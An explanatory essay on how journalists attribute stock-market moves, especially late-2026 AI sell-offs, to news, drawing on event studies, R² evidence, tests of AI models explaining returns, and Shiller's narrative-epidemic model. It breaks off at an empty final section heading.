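# AI Hype, Stories Told After Stock Market Moves, and the Record of Market Forecasts

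## What it takes to explain a market move

An attribution is a statement, made after a price has moved, of what caused the move. Financial journalists write attributions every trading day, and in 2025 and 2026 many were about artificial intelligence. On Friday, December 4, 2026, the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, fell 1.47%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) attributed the fall to worries that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was selling less than it had planned.

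Other reporters gave other causes for the same afternoon's drop. The Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), opened with a report that Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, would file its quarterly accounts late. AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) pointed to a deeper doubt about whether AI can earn enough to pay for all the chips and data centers. The US government had also reported that morning that the economy had unexpectedly lost jobs. Each of these explanations may be partly right, but the closing prices alone don't show how much each cause contributed.

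### Profits, discount rates and sellers

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits, which the company either pays out as dividends or reinvests in order to pay larger ones later. Investors value money due in ten years less than money in hand. The standard theory therefore shrinks each expected payment according to how far off it lies, and adds up the results:

P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

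P is the price, D₁ and D₂ are the dividends that investors expect next year and the year after, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return they demand for holding the share. The discount rate is the interest rate on safe government bonds plus a premium for bearing risk, and either can change without any news about the company.

No single year matters much in this sum. Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen (2022), in *A Stock Return Decomposition Using Observables*, give the example of a dividend ten years away that accounts for 2% of today's price. If investors come to expect that dividend to be 10% larger, the price rises by 0.2%. A rise in one year's discount rate has a larger effect because it also lowers the present value of every later dividend. If the dividends from year ten onward make up 90% of the price, raising the rate for year ten alone by one percentage point lowers the price by about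 0.9%. So a company that misses its sales target for one quarter and then returns to its old path should lose very little value. If its shares fall by 10%, something else has changed, most likely what investors expect in the distant years or the return they demand.

Small changes in investors' assumptions about growth or the discount rate can move prices a lot. If dividends grow at a steady rate g forever, their present value is P = D₁/(r − g), where D₁ is next year's dividend and r is the discount rate. A share that will pay $4 next year, with growth of 4% and a discount rate of 8%, is worth $100. Its value falls to about $89 if the growth rate drops to 3.5% or if the discount rate rises to 8.5%. A reporter who has only the price can therefore attribute the same 11% fall to either "growth fears" or "rate fears".

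Telling the two apart takes data other than stock prices. Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen used bond yields, option prices and analysts' profit forecasts, and found that similar declines had different causes. The declines of 2008 and early 2020 came from higher risk premiums and, to a lesser extent, lower expected profits. In 2022, the cause was higher inflation-adjusted interest rates.

Selling may also move prices by itself. In the simplest theory it has little effect, because buyers step in as soon as a share becomes cheap relative to its future dividends. Gabaix and Koijen (2021), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, argue that few large investors are free to do this, since many funds must keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares. They estimate that moving $1 from bonds into shares raises the total value of the market by about $5, with a range of $3 to $8, and that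 withdrawals work the same way in reverse. The size of the effect is unsettled. According to *Granular Instrumental Variables* (2026), standard models imply only 5 to 10 cents, while estimates for individual shares run from about 30 cents to $1.20. If the higher figures are anywhere near right, heavy selling by funds that need cash can push prices down on a day without important news. Blaming that day's AI headline would then be wrong even if every fact in the story were true.

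### Why only the surprise counts

The current price already reflects what investors expect, so expected news is "priced in". An announcement should move the price only to the extent that it differs from those expectations.

MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, applied this rule when demonstrating the event study, a method that measures the average price reaction to many dated events of one kind. He compared 600 quarterly profit announcements by 30 large American companies with the average analyst forecast for each. Profits more than 2.5% above the forecast counted as good news, profits more than 2.5% below it as bad news, and anything in between as no news, so a company could report a strong quarter and fall into any of the three groups. This gave 189 cases of good news, 238 of bad news and 173 of no news.

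The same arithmetic applies to the Federal Reserve's meeting of December 8–9, 2026. On December 4, Xinhua reported, futures prices implied a roughly 95% chance of a quarter-point rise in interest rates. If the only alternative is no change, investors expect a rise of about 0.24 percentage points on average. A quarter-point rise would then surprise them by about 0.01 points, and no rise would surprise them by 0.24 points in the other direction. Bernanke and Kuttner (2004) found in *What Explains the Stock Market's Reaction to Federal Reserve Policy?* that an unexpected quarter-point cut went with a gain of about 1% in broad share indexes. At that rate, the expected rise should lower share prices by about 0.05%, while no change should lift them by nearly 1%.

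Company news is harder to treat this way because nobody quotes odds on it. OpenAI's annualized revenue stood at about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter. But the surprise for investors was the gap between $50 billion and what they had expected, and no one published their expectations. Investors also had some warning. Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*, recalled a Financial Times report that OpenAI had lowered the goal of its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

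### Splitting one day's return

Even a real surprise shares the day with everything else that moves prices. To isolate it, researchers compute the abnormal return, the part of a share's return that is left after they remove what the market, and often the sector, would predict:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rₘ)

R is the share's return on the day and Rₘ is the market's. β is the number of percentage points the share typically moves when the market moves by one. α is the share's typical return when the market is flat, which is close to zero for a single day. Researchers estimate α and β from an earlier period, for instance the 120 trading days before the event, so that the event doesn't affect the estimates.

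Suppose a chip maker with an α of zero and a β of 1.5 falls 8% on a day when the market falls 2%. Its normal return is 1.5 × −2% = −3%, so its abnormal return is −8% − (−3%) = −5%. Suppose also that chip shares as a group, which have the same β, fall 5% that day, and that the company usually moves one for one with the group. The market then accounts for 3 points of the company's fall, the chip sector for another 2, and the company itself for the remaining 3.

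| What the analyst removes | Normal return | Left for company news to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | −8% |
| The market's fall, point for point | −2% | −6% |
| The market's fall times β | −3% | −5% |
| The chip sector's fall | −5% | −3% |

The right row depends on the news. A scandal inside one company should mostly not affect its rivals, so the last row fits. A report that customers are ordering fewer AI chips hurts every chip maker, and an analyst who subtracted the sector's fall would also remove part of the effect under study.

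Nvidia fell 7.81% on December 4. The Philadelphia index of chip shares fell 6.4%, according to a market report in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026). Subtraction attributes 1.5 points of Nvidia's fall to the market, 4.9 to the chip sector beyond the market, and 1.4 to Nvidia alone. This split is crude because it sets every β to one, and because Nvidia weighs heavily in both indexes, so part of its own fall is counted as theirs. Still, Arm fell more than 10% and AMD more than 8%, and neither was the company with the late accounts. The late filing is a weak explanation for most of Nvidia's loss unless investors took it as a sign about demand for chips in general.

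An error in β matters most when the market moves sharply. If the true β is 1.8 and the analyst uses 1.5, the error is 0.15 points when the market moves 0.5%, and 1.8 points when it moves 6%. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) reexamined a study of politically connected firms around the announcement of a new US Treasury Secretary in the 2008 crisis, when daily returns passed 6% on several of the days it covered. Under the original method, the connections appeared to have a large effect on share prices. The effect disappeared when Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu instead compared the firms with a portfolio of other shares chosen to match their earlier returns. AI sell-offs are also days of sharp moves, so an abnormal return measured on one needs a wide margin of error.

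### Four claims in one headline

The Nasdaq, an index heavy in technology companies, fell 147 points on a Monday in September 2026. CBS News reported the drop under the headline *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). The word "after" literally gives only the order of events, but many readers will infer that the executives' call caused the slump, that it caused all of it, and perhaps that an alert investor would have seen it coming. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

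An explanation that attributes a market move to news has to show that the news came first, which requires knowing the time of each. The Wall Street Journal published its report on OpenAI late on Thursday, December 3. In Tokyo's Friday session, SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7%, a reversal that AP linked to the report. A change of direction within one session is better evidence of the order of events than two daily closing prices. If a fall begins before publication, either the news leaked or something else started the fall.

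To show that news caused a move, we need to know what the return would have been that day without the announcement, with everything else unchanged. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu define the effect of an event as the observed return minus this counterfactual return, and they consider it nearly impossible to pin down for a single company because nobody can observe the counterfactual. An abnormal return is an estimate of the effect, and it is a bad estimate if the model of the normal return is bad. The case that the news caused the move is stronger if the news was a surprise, if no other news about the company arrived in the same hours, and if the companies most exposed to the news moved most.

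The last of these checks looks promising for the OpenAI report. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, fell 12%, while OpenAI's rival Anthropic closed 4% higher. Deutscher suggested that investors might see OpenAI's smaller funding round as good for Anthropic. But a few hours before the close, AP reported Anthropic down 1%. A check on exposure is much more useful if someone writes down, before looking at the prices, which shares should rise and which should fall.

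It also helps to average over many companies whose announcements fell on unrelated dates, because the effects of other events on those days tend to cancel out. For this reason, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu treat the result for one firm as a case study. The average shows how shares typically respond to a type of news, but it cannot establish why one share moved on a particular day.

A headline that names a single cause for a market move implies that the cause explains the whole move. Nvidia's shareholders had several pieces of news to consider by that Friday: the late filing, the OpenAI report, the jobs figures, and a hearing the day before at which senators questioned the chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China. To credit one of these with the whole fall, an analyst would have to show that the others had no effect on the price. The general evidence is discouraging for such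 claims, since *Accounting for News* (Wang, Rachev and Fabozzi, 2026) found that the text of American companies' regulatory announcements accounted for 5.5% of the variance in their returns on the day.

**The claim that the move could have been foreseen** can be supported only by a forecast that was dated before the outcome and can be scored against it. A correct account of the cause doesn't support the claim and may even count against it. If the price moved because the news surprised investors, then the previous day's public information did not reveal what was coming. Someone inside OpenAI who knew the sales figures might still have foreseen the move.

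### Why an attribution and a forecast need different tests

Someone explaining a past market move knows the outcome and may use everything that came to light later, such as Nvidia's admission of a serious weakness in its financial controls. The right test of the explanation is whether the price would have moved this way without the named cause. It doesn't matter whether anyone could have known beforehand.

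To judge a forecaster, a scorer collects many dated forecasts, including the failures, and compares them with a simple rule such as "no change". The forecaster's reasons do not affect the score. An investor who sold Nvidia on December 3 for fear of rising interest rates would have made a good call for a bad reason, since bond yields fell the next day. One such success is weak evidence that the investor's next call will be right.

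Wang and colleagues used the same announcements to measure how well the text explained the price reaction and how well it predicted later returns. When a company filed outside trading hours, the part of the reaction that the text could explain was largely complete by the time the market next opened. For someone who read the text and traded at that day's close, sorting shares by the content of the announcements gave a return spread of 0.39 percentage points over the following week in 2017–2023, before trading costs.

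A test of forecasts must also exclude look-ahead, the use of information that did not exist on the forecast date. This is a particular risk with AI models because their training data may include the outcome. Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves* describes how Ralph Koijen and Bradford Levy avoided this problem by testing three models live on nearly 2,000 profit announcements in late 2025. The models had access to the earnings calls, so they were predicting how investors would react to news that was already out, which is easier than predicting the news.

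## How much of a market move the news explains

The 5.5% that Wang and colleagues measured for regulatory announcements belongs to a long series of such figures, and most of them are low. Economists usually state them as an R², the share of the variation in returns that a model accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of returns from their average)

A model with an R² of 0% does no better than guessing the average return every time, and a model with an R² of 100% matches every return exactly. R² is calculated from squared errors, so a model with a low R² has errors almost as large as those from guessing the average. If a share typically moves 2% a day, a model with an R² of 5.5% is still off by about 1.94% on a typical day, and one with an R² of 20% is off by about 1.79%.

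The same news can also produce very different figures, depending on whether the model had access to the returns it was supposed to explain.

### The market as a whole

In a classic 1989 study, the economists David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers tested how much of the American stock market's movement news could explain. They used past data to predict economic figures such as industrial production, inflation and interest rates, and counted the difference between the actual and predicted figures as news. This news explained no more than about a third of the variation in monthly market returns, even though their regression set the weight on each kind of news to fit those same returns. They also examined the fifty largest one-day moves since the Second World War and found that many fell on days without major news.

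In *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?*, Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2021) started from big market moves and looked up the articles journalists had written about them before the market reopened. Their 2025 revision covers 8,049 daily jumps in 19 national markets. For the United States, a jump is a rise or fall of at least 2.5%, and there were 1,179 between 1900 and 2023. These jumps make up 3.5% of US trading days but account for half of the sum of squared daily returns. More than 45 trained readers sorted the journalists' explanations into 17 categories, including one for articles that gave no reason or called the cause unknown.

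Journalists gave no identifiable reason for 17% of the US jumps. Over the past 90 years this share has fallen from about 35% to 10% in both the United States and Britain. Baker and colleagues think it fell because companies now disclose more, economic statistics have improved and financial reporters have become more professional.

Newspapers explain smaller moves less often. Between 1945 and 2019, 9.6% of next-day articles about jumps above the threshold offered no explanation, compared with 17.2% of articles about moves between 2% and 2.5%. In a small random sample of ordinary days, the figure was 43%. The S&P 500 fell 1.47% on December 4, 2026, well below the threshold for a jump, but reporters readily gave causes for the fall.

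Baker and colleagues counted the days on which a journalist offered a reason, so their count does not show that news explains the other 83% of jumps. They say they did not test whether the size of the moves had come to reflect fundamentals better. A reporter may correctly blame a bad jobs report for a 4% fall when the report justified a fall of only 1%.

They also scored how clear the cause of each jump was. For every article, a reader rated from 1 to 3 how confidently the journalist explained the jump and how easy it was to identify and classify the main reason. The clarity measure combines these ratings with how often pairs of readers agreed and whether the journalist gave any explanation. For Wall Street Journal articles since 1980, two readers picked the same one of the 17 categories 78% of the time. Agreement was much lower between readers of different newspapers, because the newspapers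 gave different explanations.

The 5% rise of December 26, 2018 was one of the unclear cases. According to the Wall Street Journal, investors could not explain the swings. The New York Times credited early reports of strong holiday shopping. The Los Angeles Times gave three explanations over nine paragraphs, including a US government delegation's planned visit to China.

Newspaper explanations of market jumps do contain information. Jumps that journalists attribute to monetary policy occur much more often on the day of a Federal Reserve meeting or the day after, and no more often after elections. Market volatility is also lower in the two weeks after these jumps than after other jumps. Random attributions would not produce these patterns. A next-day account of a very large move is therefore decent evidence of the type of news involved, though not of how much of the move that news caused.

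### Individual shares

Richard Roll's 1988 study is the standard reference for single companies. Roll regressed the returns of large American companies on broad economic influences and on the returns of other companies in the same industry. Together these explained an average of about 35% of the variation in monthly returns and 20% in daily returns. Roll then dropped the days around press reports about each company. The share explained barely rose, though it should have risen a lot if public news caused much of the remaining variation. Roll thought the unexplained variation might come from traders with private information or from occasional frenzies unrelated to any concrete information.

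Jacob Boudoukh and co-authors later argued that Roll's method had counted too many irrelevant articles as news. They used text analysis to pick out articles that report an identifiable event at the company, then compared how closely shares followed the market on days with and without such news. The market accounted for 33% of the variation (the R²) on days without identified news and only 16% on days with it. The lower figure is evidence that news matters, because a company's own event makes its shares move independently of the market. This difference did not show up under Roll's broader definition of news.

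Neither result measures how much a reader could have worked out from the text. Wang and colleagues come closer to that with 466,000 regulatory filings from 2014 to 2023. Their 5.5% comes from a model that used some data from later quarters to estimate how text related to returns in each quarter. When they allowed only earlier data, the text still accounted for 4.7% of the variance in 2017–2023, compared with 5.4% under the first method for the same years.

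That small part of the return accounts for 28% of the relation between event-day returns and sales growth over the following year, and for 60% a month after a profit announcement. The other 95% of event-day variance was therefore much less related to the company's later sales, per unit of variance.

### Earnings days

Quarterly results are the most favorable case for explaining price moves with news, because they are scheduled in advance, concern one company, and can be compared with analysts' forecasts to measure the surprise. Yet the gap between reported and forecast earnings per share explains only about 5% of same-day price moves, according to Chicago Booth. Koijen and Levy (2026) report in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* that standard benchmarks explain 8% and their best AI systems close to 20%.

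In the live test of late 2025, Koijen and Levy combined the predictions of off-the-shelf models with the earnings surprise and got an R² of 11% to 16%. When the models were given summaries about 28 times shorter than the full transcripts of the earnings calls, the R² was 11% to 15%. Most of the information the models could use was apparently in the main points of the call.

Koijen and Levy then tried two ways of using past mistakes to improve the models' instructions. The first reduced the squared errors in training by about 30% but did little to raise the share of variation explained, because it mostly corrected a general optimism. Suppose a model predicts gains of 4% and 2% for two stocks that actually rise 1% and fall 1%. Subtracting three points from both predictions removes the whole error, but the model is no better at telling the two stocks apart. The new instructions were to treat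 record profits and 20% growth as neutral, because investors already expect such success from public companies.

The second method had the model build a rulebook from its successes and failures. One rule predicted a poor reaction when an unprofitable company reported fast sales growth but did not narrow its losses. The method raised R² to about 17% for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. An open competition to beat these results began in July 2026, so the figure may rise. For now, more than 80% of the variation remains unexplained even when the model has the date, the company and the full text of the news.

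A company's results can clearly trigger a share price move but explain little of its size. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly 13% of its value after reporting on October 28, 2026. In Acadian Asset Management's *Earnings-Day Volatility Is a Feature, Not a Bug*, the economist Owen Lamont rejects the idea that such a move is a symptom of an AI frenzy, because share prices should respond to fundamental news. He doesn't claim that 13% was the right amount. A market can react to news, as a rational one must, and still move by the wrong amount.

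### What seeing the outcome adds

The models in that test had to produce their answers before they were given the return. People who write market reports already know the return, which raises the question of how much that knowledge alone improves the fit of their explanations. *Explaining Realized Returns* (Kelly, Su and Zhang, 2026) revisits Roll's problem with generative AI, using the reasons that daily market summaries give for the market's moves. It adds information in steps and uses the rise in R² at each step to measure what the new information contributed.

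In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) built such a ladder for single shares in the S&P 500, using returns from January to July 2026. They also ran a blinded test of whether AI models can trade on news, removing company names, dates and all mentions of price moves from the articles. The models return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. One, Laya-Fin, is an open model that the researchers trained further on news and returns from 2024 and 2025. Another, d1-ultra, is a commercial product.

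The ladder starts with the market and the company's sector, which together explain 25.3% of the daily variance. Dehkordi and colleagues subtract this part, and the remaining steps concern only the company's own move. For each step they compute

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²

where y is the company's own move on a given day, in units of its typical daily move, and ŷ is the value that a regression predicts from the model's answers. The benchmark is a guess of zero, which amounts to saying that the company will do exactly as well as its market and sector imply. They fitted the regressions on data from 2025 and scored them on 2026, so a relationship that held only by chance in 2025 would earn nothing. Days without news stay in the sample, as in Roll's study.

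In the next step, the model gets the news published between the previous close and 9:15 a.m., shortly before trading starts. It assigns probabilities to nine outcomes, from a very large fall to a very large rise. Then it gets all of the day's news. In the last step, d1-ultra also gets the share's actual move that day and has to explain it.

| Information available to the model | Laya-Fin, R² | d1-ultra, R² |
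|---|---|---|
| News before the market opens | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| All of the day's news | 0.25% | 0.82% |
| All of the day's news and the move itself | does not answer this question | 15.8% |

The 0.25% and 0.82% are tiny, though Dehkordi and colleagues could distinguish both from zero. About half of Laya-Fin's explanatory power and a third of d1-ultra's was already available before the market opened. The d1-ultra figure may be too high. The model came out in October 2026, after the test period, and picked the hidden company out of four candidates in 74% of cases, so its training data may have included accounts of these moves.

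The last step adds the share's move, the market's move and the trading volume, and R² becomes about nineteen times as large. The model, companies, days and news stay the same, so the difference of about 15 percentage points measures how much knowing the outcome improves the fit of an explanation. On days with news, R² reaches 37.5%.

The extra fit arises because the model is given the price move before it explains it. If a company raises its sales forecast and warns of higher costs on the same morning, a model will cite the costs if it is given a 6% fall in the shares, and the sales forecast if it is given a 6% rise. Both explanations sound reasonable, and each reveals the direction of the move. A regression that predicts the move from the explanation will then succeed, because the move helped to produce the explanation. The same applies to a person who reads the closing price before looking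 for a reason.

The explanation may still be true. Seeing the outcome can legitimately help, since a 6% fall is evidence that investors cared more about the costs than about the sales forecast. The 15 points could come partly from such insight and partly from fitting the explanation to the outcome, and R² can't separate the two.

Dehkordi and colleagues tested whether the explained part of a move lasts longer over the following days than the unexplained part. It should if the explanation identifies a real change in the company's prospects, since some of the unexplained part may be noise that fades. The coefficient on the explained part was −0.062, where a positive number would have meant that explained moves last longer. If anything, explained moves reversed slightly more. So an explanation that fits a move well is no reason to expect the move to last.

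The test covers only one commercial model, seven months and the largest American companies, and Dehkordi and colleagues reported no more than a null result. Unexplained moves may last because traders acted on real information that never reached the press. Explained and unexplained moves would then look alike even if every explanation were correct.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that returns over the week after a filing added about a tenth to the part of the move that the text explained and almost nothing to the rest of that day's move. They estimated the explained part from the text alone, whereas d1-ultra was given that day's return. That could explain the disagreement, but the samples also differ. The extra drift after filings appeared mainly in smaller companies, which the S&P 500 leaves out.

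### Numbers and stories

How well a price move holds up seems to depend on the kind of news behind it. In *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026) studied 4.57 million articles on roughly 3,000 American shares, published between 2023 and 2026. They used AI models to sort the articles by type of event and by whether each was good, bad or neutral for the company. They then grouped the articles into events and measured abnormal returns from five trading days before publication to twenty days after.

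The 364,405 events with neutral coverage served as a placebo test, since the direction of the news could have no effect there. Over the month after neutral coverage, small companies' shares trailed their benchmark by 0.92%, medium-sized ones by 0.58% and large ones by 0.34%. Shares drifted similarly after days without any news, so the shortfall came from a benchmark that fit these years poorly, not from publicity. If a small company's shares trail the benchmark by 0.5% in the month after good news, the price seems to have reversed. But comparable shares trailed by 0.92% after neutral coverage, so the good news was followed by a relative gain of 0.42 percentage points.

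With this correction, markets underreacted to numbers and overreacted to stories. After earnings, dividends, company guidance and analysts' actions, prices kept drifting for weeks in the direction of the news. After product launches, economic commentary and leadership changes, prices reversed part of their move. The result for product launches, which include new AI models, is the least certain. When Kargarzadeh and colleagues compared launches only with neutral coverage of other launches, the estimate crossed zero.

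Two other studies are consistent with this. *The Inefficient Pricing of News* (Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports that investors underreact to quantitative topics and to news with a negative tone. In Dehkordi and colleagues' data, prices twenty days later had moved 78% of the way to the value d1-ultra inferred from numerical news, but not at all toward the value it inferred from narrative news. Their study shares its news feed and several authors with Kargarzadeh and colleagues, so it is not an independent confirmation.

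Some of the articles also followed the price. Shares with good or bad earnings news moved 1.41% in the direction of the news from five days before publication through the day itself. When Kargarzadeh and colleagues kept only the first report of each story, the move shrank to 1.02%, so part of what looked like the market anticipating the news was journalists writing about a move that had already happened. The same problem can affect any study that relates the tone of coverage to returns, because a falling share attracts gloomy articles. The study's R² will then include some influence of prices on the news.

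### What the unexplained part may contain

Low R² figures don't establish that most price movement is noise, partly because the measurement tools are crude. Wang and colleagues used only official filings and a model that is linear in its representation of the text, so anything in press reports or in more complicated patterns counts as unexplained. Dehkordi and colleagues used headlines and snippets. In each case, a better model with more material could explain more of the movement, as Koijen and Levy's improvement on the earnings surprise demonstrates.

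The most favorable figure comes from the 2019 version of Boudoukh and co-authors' research, which found that identified news accounts for 49.6% of company-specific volatility between one day's close and the next day's open, against 12.4% during trading hours. The overnight figure is far above the 0.82% on Dehkordi and colleagues' ladder, but the two measure different things. Boudoukh and co-authors compared how much shares move when relevant news arrives with how much they move otherwise, so all the extra movement after a lawsuit or merger counts as explained, whichever way the shares went. The ladder measures how well the direction and size of a return can be predicted from the text. News can therefore cause a great deal of volatility even if hardly anyone could derive the return from the text.

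Private information could account for more of the rest. A fund that learns from suppliers that a chip maker's orders are weakening will sell, and the price will fall for a good reason that no newspaper has reported yet. Such moves should last, and later news should confirm the reason for them.

Order flow is another possible explanation, if Gabaix and Koijen are right about how strongly it moves prices. A price fall caused only by a fund selling to raise cash should partly reverse once other buyers arrive. Wang and colleagues found that price moves on days without news partly reverse, which fits this account but also fits overreaction.

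In principle, one could tell the causes apart by waiting to see whether a move lasts, but this rarely works for a single share. If the share typically moves 2% a day, its return over the next five days will typically vary by about 4.5% for unrelated reasons. If a 5% fall reverses by a tenth, the share gains back half a point, which is far too little to notice amid that variation. Only averages over thousands of such moves can show the difference.

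## How an explanation is produced and spreads

A market reporter usually has a single afternoon to explain the day's move. For decades, the best-known American market report was the Wall Street Journal's daily column "Abreast of the Market". According to *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* (Tetlock, 2007), its writer usually started between 2:30 and 3 p.m., before the New York market closed, and finished just after the closing bell. Much of the column consisted of explanations from brokers and analysts. Vermont Royster, a former editor of the paper, said in 1986 that whatever the market did, "somebody will have a ready explanation."

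One judgment can then appear in many places. Dow Jones Newswires sent the column to finance professionals the same afternoon, and the newspaper printed it the next morning. The Reuters report on the fall of December 4, 2026 also ran in The Straits Times in Singapore. A reader who sees the same cause given three times may think three sources confirmed it independently. But when Baker and colleagues compared newspapers, they found that reporters who work independently often disagree about the cause.

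The wording of an explanation can become more definite as it spreads. A reporter who writes that shares fell "amid" worries about AI spending claims only that the two things happened together, while one who writes "triggered by" claims that the worries caused the fall. Chip shares fell steeply in January 2025 after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a cheap model, and anyone who calls that fall "the DeepSeek sell-off" repeats the explanation just by naming the event. Xinhua's headline on December 4 already used "AI sell-off" as the name of a continuing episode that had deepened. Editors probably cut qualifiers first when they shorten a story, though this is a guess.

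### Whether market columns move prices

Tetlock tested whether the Journal's column affected trading or only described it. For each column from 1984 to 1999, a computer program counted the words in each of 77 categories from a Harvard dictionary. A statistical procedure then found the combination of categories that varied most from day to day. Tetlock called this combination pessimism because words of negative outlook, weakness, failure and falling dominated it.

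When a column was one standard deviation more pessimistic than usual, the next day's return on the Dow Jones index was 0.081 percentage points lower. The index recovered 0.068 percentage points over the following four trading days. Bad news about companies' profits should lower prices permanently, and old news should not move them. The brief dip instead fits an account in which pessimistic investors sell and others buy from them at slightly lower prices. The market also influenced the columns, which became more pessimistic after it fell.

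These results don't show whether the column made investors gloomy or picked up a mood they already had. *Journalists and the Stock Market* (Dougal, Engelberg and colleagues, 2011) used the newspaper's staff schedule to address this problem. Between 1970 and 2007, 25 journalists wrote more than 80% of the columns. They took turns, often in a regular pattern, with one writing from Monday to Thursday and another on Fridays. The schedule had little to do with the news, so a consistent difference in returns after different writers' columns suggests that the writing affected returns.

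A standard regression explained 2.8% of the variation in daily Dow returns. Dougal and colleagues raised that to 3.8% by adding the identity of the column's writer, and to 5% by also letting each writer's influence depend on the previous day's return. After a 1% rise in the market, their estimates implied a fall of about 0.21% if Karen Talley wrote the column and a rise of about 0.32% if David McLean did.

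About half of the improvement in R² may be chance. Each step adds 50 variables to a regression on about 9,600 days, and 50 variables of pure noise would raise R² by about half a percentage point. The rest is less likely to be chance, because tests on all the writers together rejected that explanation, even when Dougal and colleagues replaced the actual writer with the one expected from the earlier schedule.

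Market reports seem to move prices, but only slightly. The S&P 500's 1.47% fall on December 4 was about eighteen times as large as the effect of an unusually pessimistic column in Tetlock's data. Lachana and Schröder (2025), who studied Wall Street Journal articles and posts from the investor website Seeking Alpha, also found that the relation between tone and market returns soon fades.

### Why reporters choose AI announcements

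An AI announcement has a date and often an exact time, so a reporter can match it to a move on the price chart. It usually comes from a company that readers know, and it is easy to turn into a list of winners and losers. The report that OpenAI was missing its revenue target immediately suggested that its supplier CoreWeave should fall and its rival Anthropic should gain. When investors start demanding a higher premium for bearing risk, there is no announcement or exact date, and a fund that sells shares to meet withdrawals seldom says so publicly. Such causes may matter more on a given day, but a reporter can't see them while writing that day's story.

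Vivid events also affect how investors judge unrelated risks. The economist Robert Shiller has surveyed institutional investors and high-income Americans since 1989. Shiller (2017) reports in *Narrative Economics* that respondents thought a stock market crash more likely if an earthquake had struck within 30 miles of them in the previous 30 days. An AI release that commentators describe as the end of an industry could easily have a similar effect, since it is at least relevant to share prices.

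The people who supply explanations seldom lose much when they are wrong. Reporters have to file a story, and admitting that nobody knows why the market moved makes a weak one. Brokers get free publicity when reporters quote them, and they earn money when clients trade. Tetlock found that trading volume rose after unusually gloomy or unusually cheerful newspaper columns, so a strong story of either kind may be good for brokers.

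Fund managers have to explain losses to their clients, and "the AI sell-off" is more comfortable to blame than their own choice of shares. Those who hold a large position also gain when a story that favors it spreads. Company executives can blame the sector when their shares fall and credit their own AI product when the shares rise. The claim that a new AI release cut another industry's market value by billions is good advertising for the developer.

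People can produce and spread these explanations without lying. Shiller borrows the term "narrative entrepreneurs" for people who shape stories for profit or influence. He also cites research in which people come to believe excuses they have invented.

### Stories as epidemics

In the crash of October 19, 1987, the Dow fell by more than 22%. Within days, Shiller sent questionnaires to individual and institutional investors asking the reasons for their behavior, and nearly 1,000 replied. No news story from that day or the preceding weekend seemed to account for what they did. They rated the fall in prices itself as the most important news, and most attributed the crash to the psychology of other investors.

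In *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash*, Shiller, Kon-Ya and Tsutsui (1988) similarly found that Japanese institutional investors were thinking more about the fall in American share prices than about any domestic news. These surveys are better evidence of what investors were thinking about than of what made them sell, since people are often poor judges of their own motives. But they do make it hard to blame the crash on a single announcement that everyone had noticed.

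If investors respond to one another, the spread of a story matters as well as its content. Shiller defines a narrative as a simple story or explanation that people want to pass on because it stirs others or serves their own interests. To describe its spread, he uses a model of infectious disease that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927:

dS/dt = −cSI

dI/dt = cSI − rI

dR/dt = rI

S is the number of people who have not yet caught the story, I is the number telling it, and R is the number who have stopped telling it. Each equation gives the rate at which one group grows or shrinks. The contagion rate c measures how readily contact between a teller and someone in S produces another teller. The recovery rate r measures how quickly tellers lose interest and is unrelated to the discount rate.

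Shiller's example starts with one teller in a group of 100, a contagion rate c of 0.005 and a recovery rate r of 0.05. At first, about 0.5 new tellers appear per unit of time (0.005 × 99 × 1), and only 0.05 drop out. The number of tellers rises until S, the number of people who have yet to catch the story, falls to 10, where cS equals r. The number of tellers then declines, although the story is just as contagious as before, and almost everyone eventually catches it.

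The ratio of c to r determines how many people a story reaches. In this group, it reaches more than half if c/r is above about 0.014. Doubling both rates makes the story spread twice as fast but leaves its final reach unchanged, so the same equations can describe an afternoon's market rumor and an economic theory that takes decades to spread. The model does not include whether the story is true, so a false explanation with a high c/r will reach more people than a correct one that is dull to repeat.

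Shiller's main example is the Laffer curve, the idea that above some point higher tax rates bring in less revenue. Adam Smith had already written that taxes can discourage work. The curve became famous after 1978, when the journalist Jude Wanniski published an account of the economist Arthur Laffer drawing it on a napkin at a Washington restaurant in 1974. Laffer could not remember the evening. Newspaper mentions of the curve peaked in 1981 and then declined for many years.

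The rise and fall of such mentions does not show that the story changed anything. In *Story Time*, a review of Shiller's later book on the subject, the economist Jonathan Portes (2020) asks why we should believe that these stories caused economic events when the events may have caused the stories. Shiller had conceded in 2017 that this possibility is hard to rule out.

The objection is strong for share prices. Suppose chip shares fall 8% because several funds have to raise cash. People talk about an AI panic for a week and then lose interest. A chart of articles about the panic would have the hump that the epidemic model predicts, even though the story had no effect on prices. To show that a story moves prices, a researcher needs something that changes the story's reach or wording without changing the news. The Journal's staff schedule did this, and the effect was small.

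### Explanations written by machines

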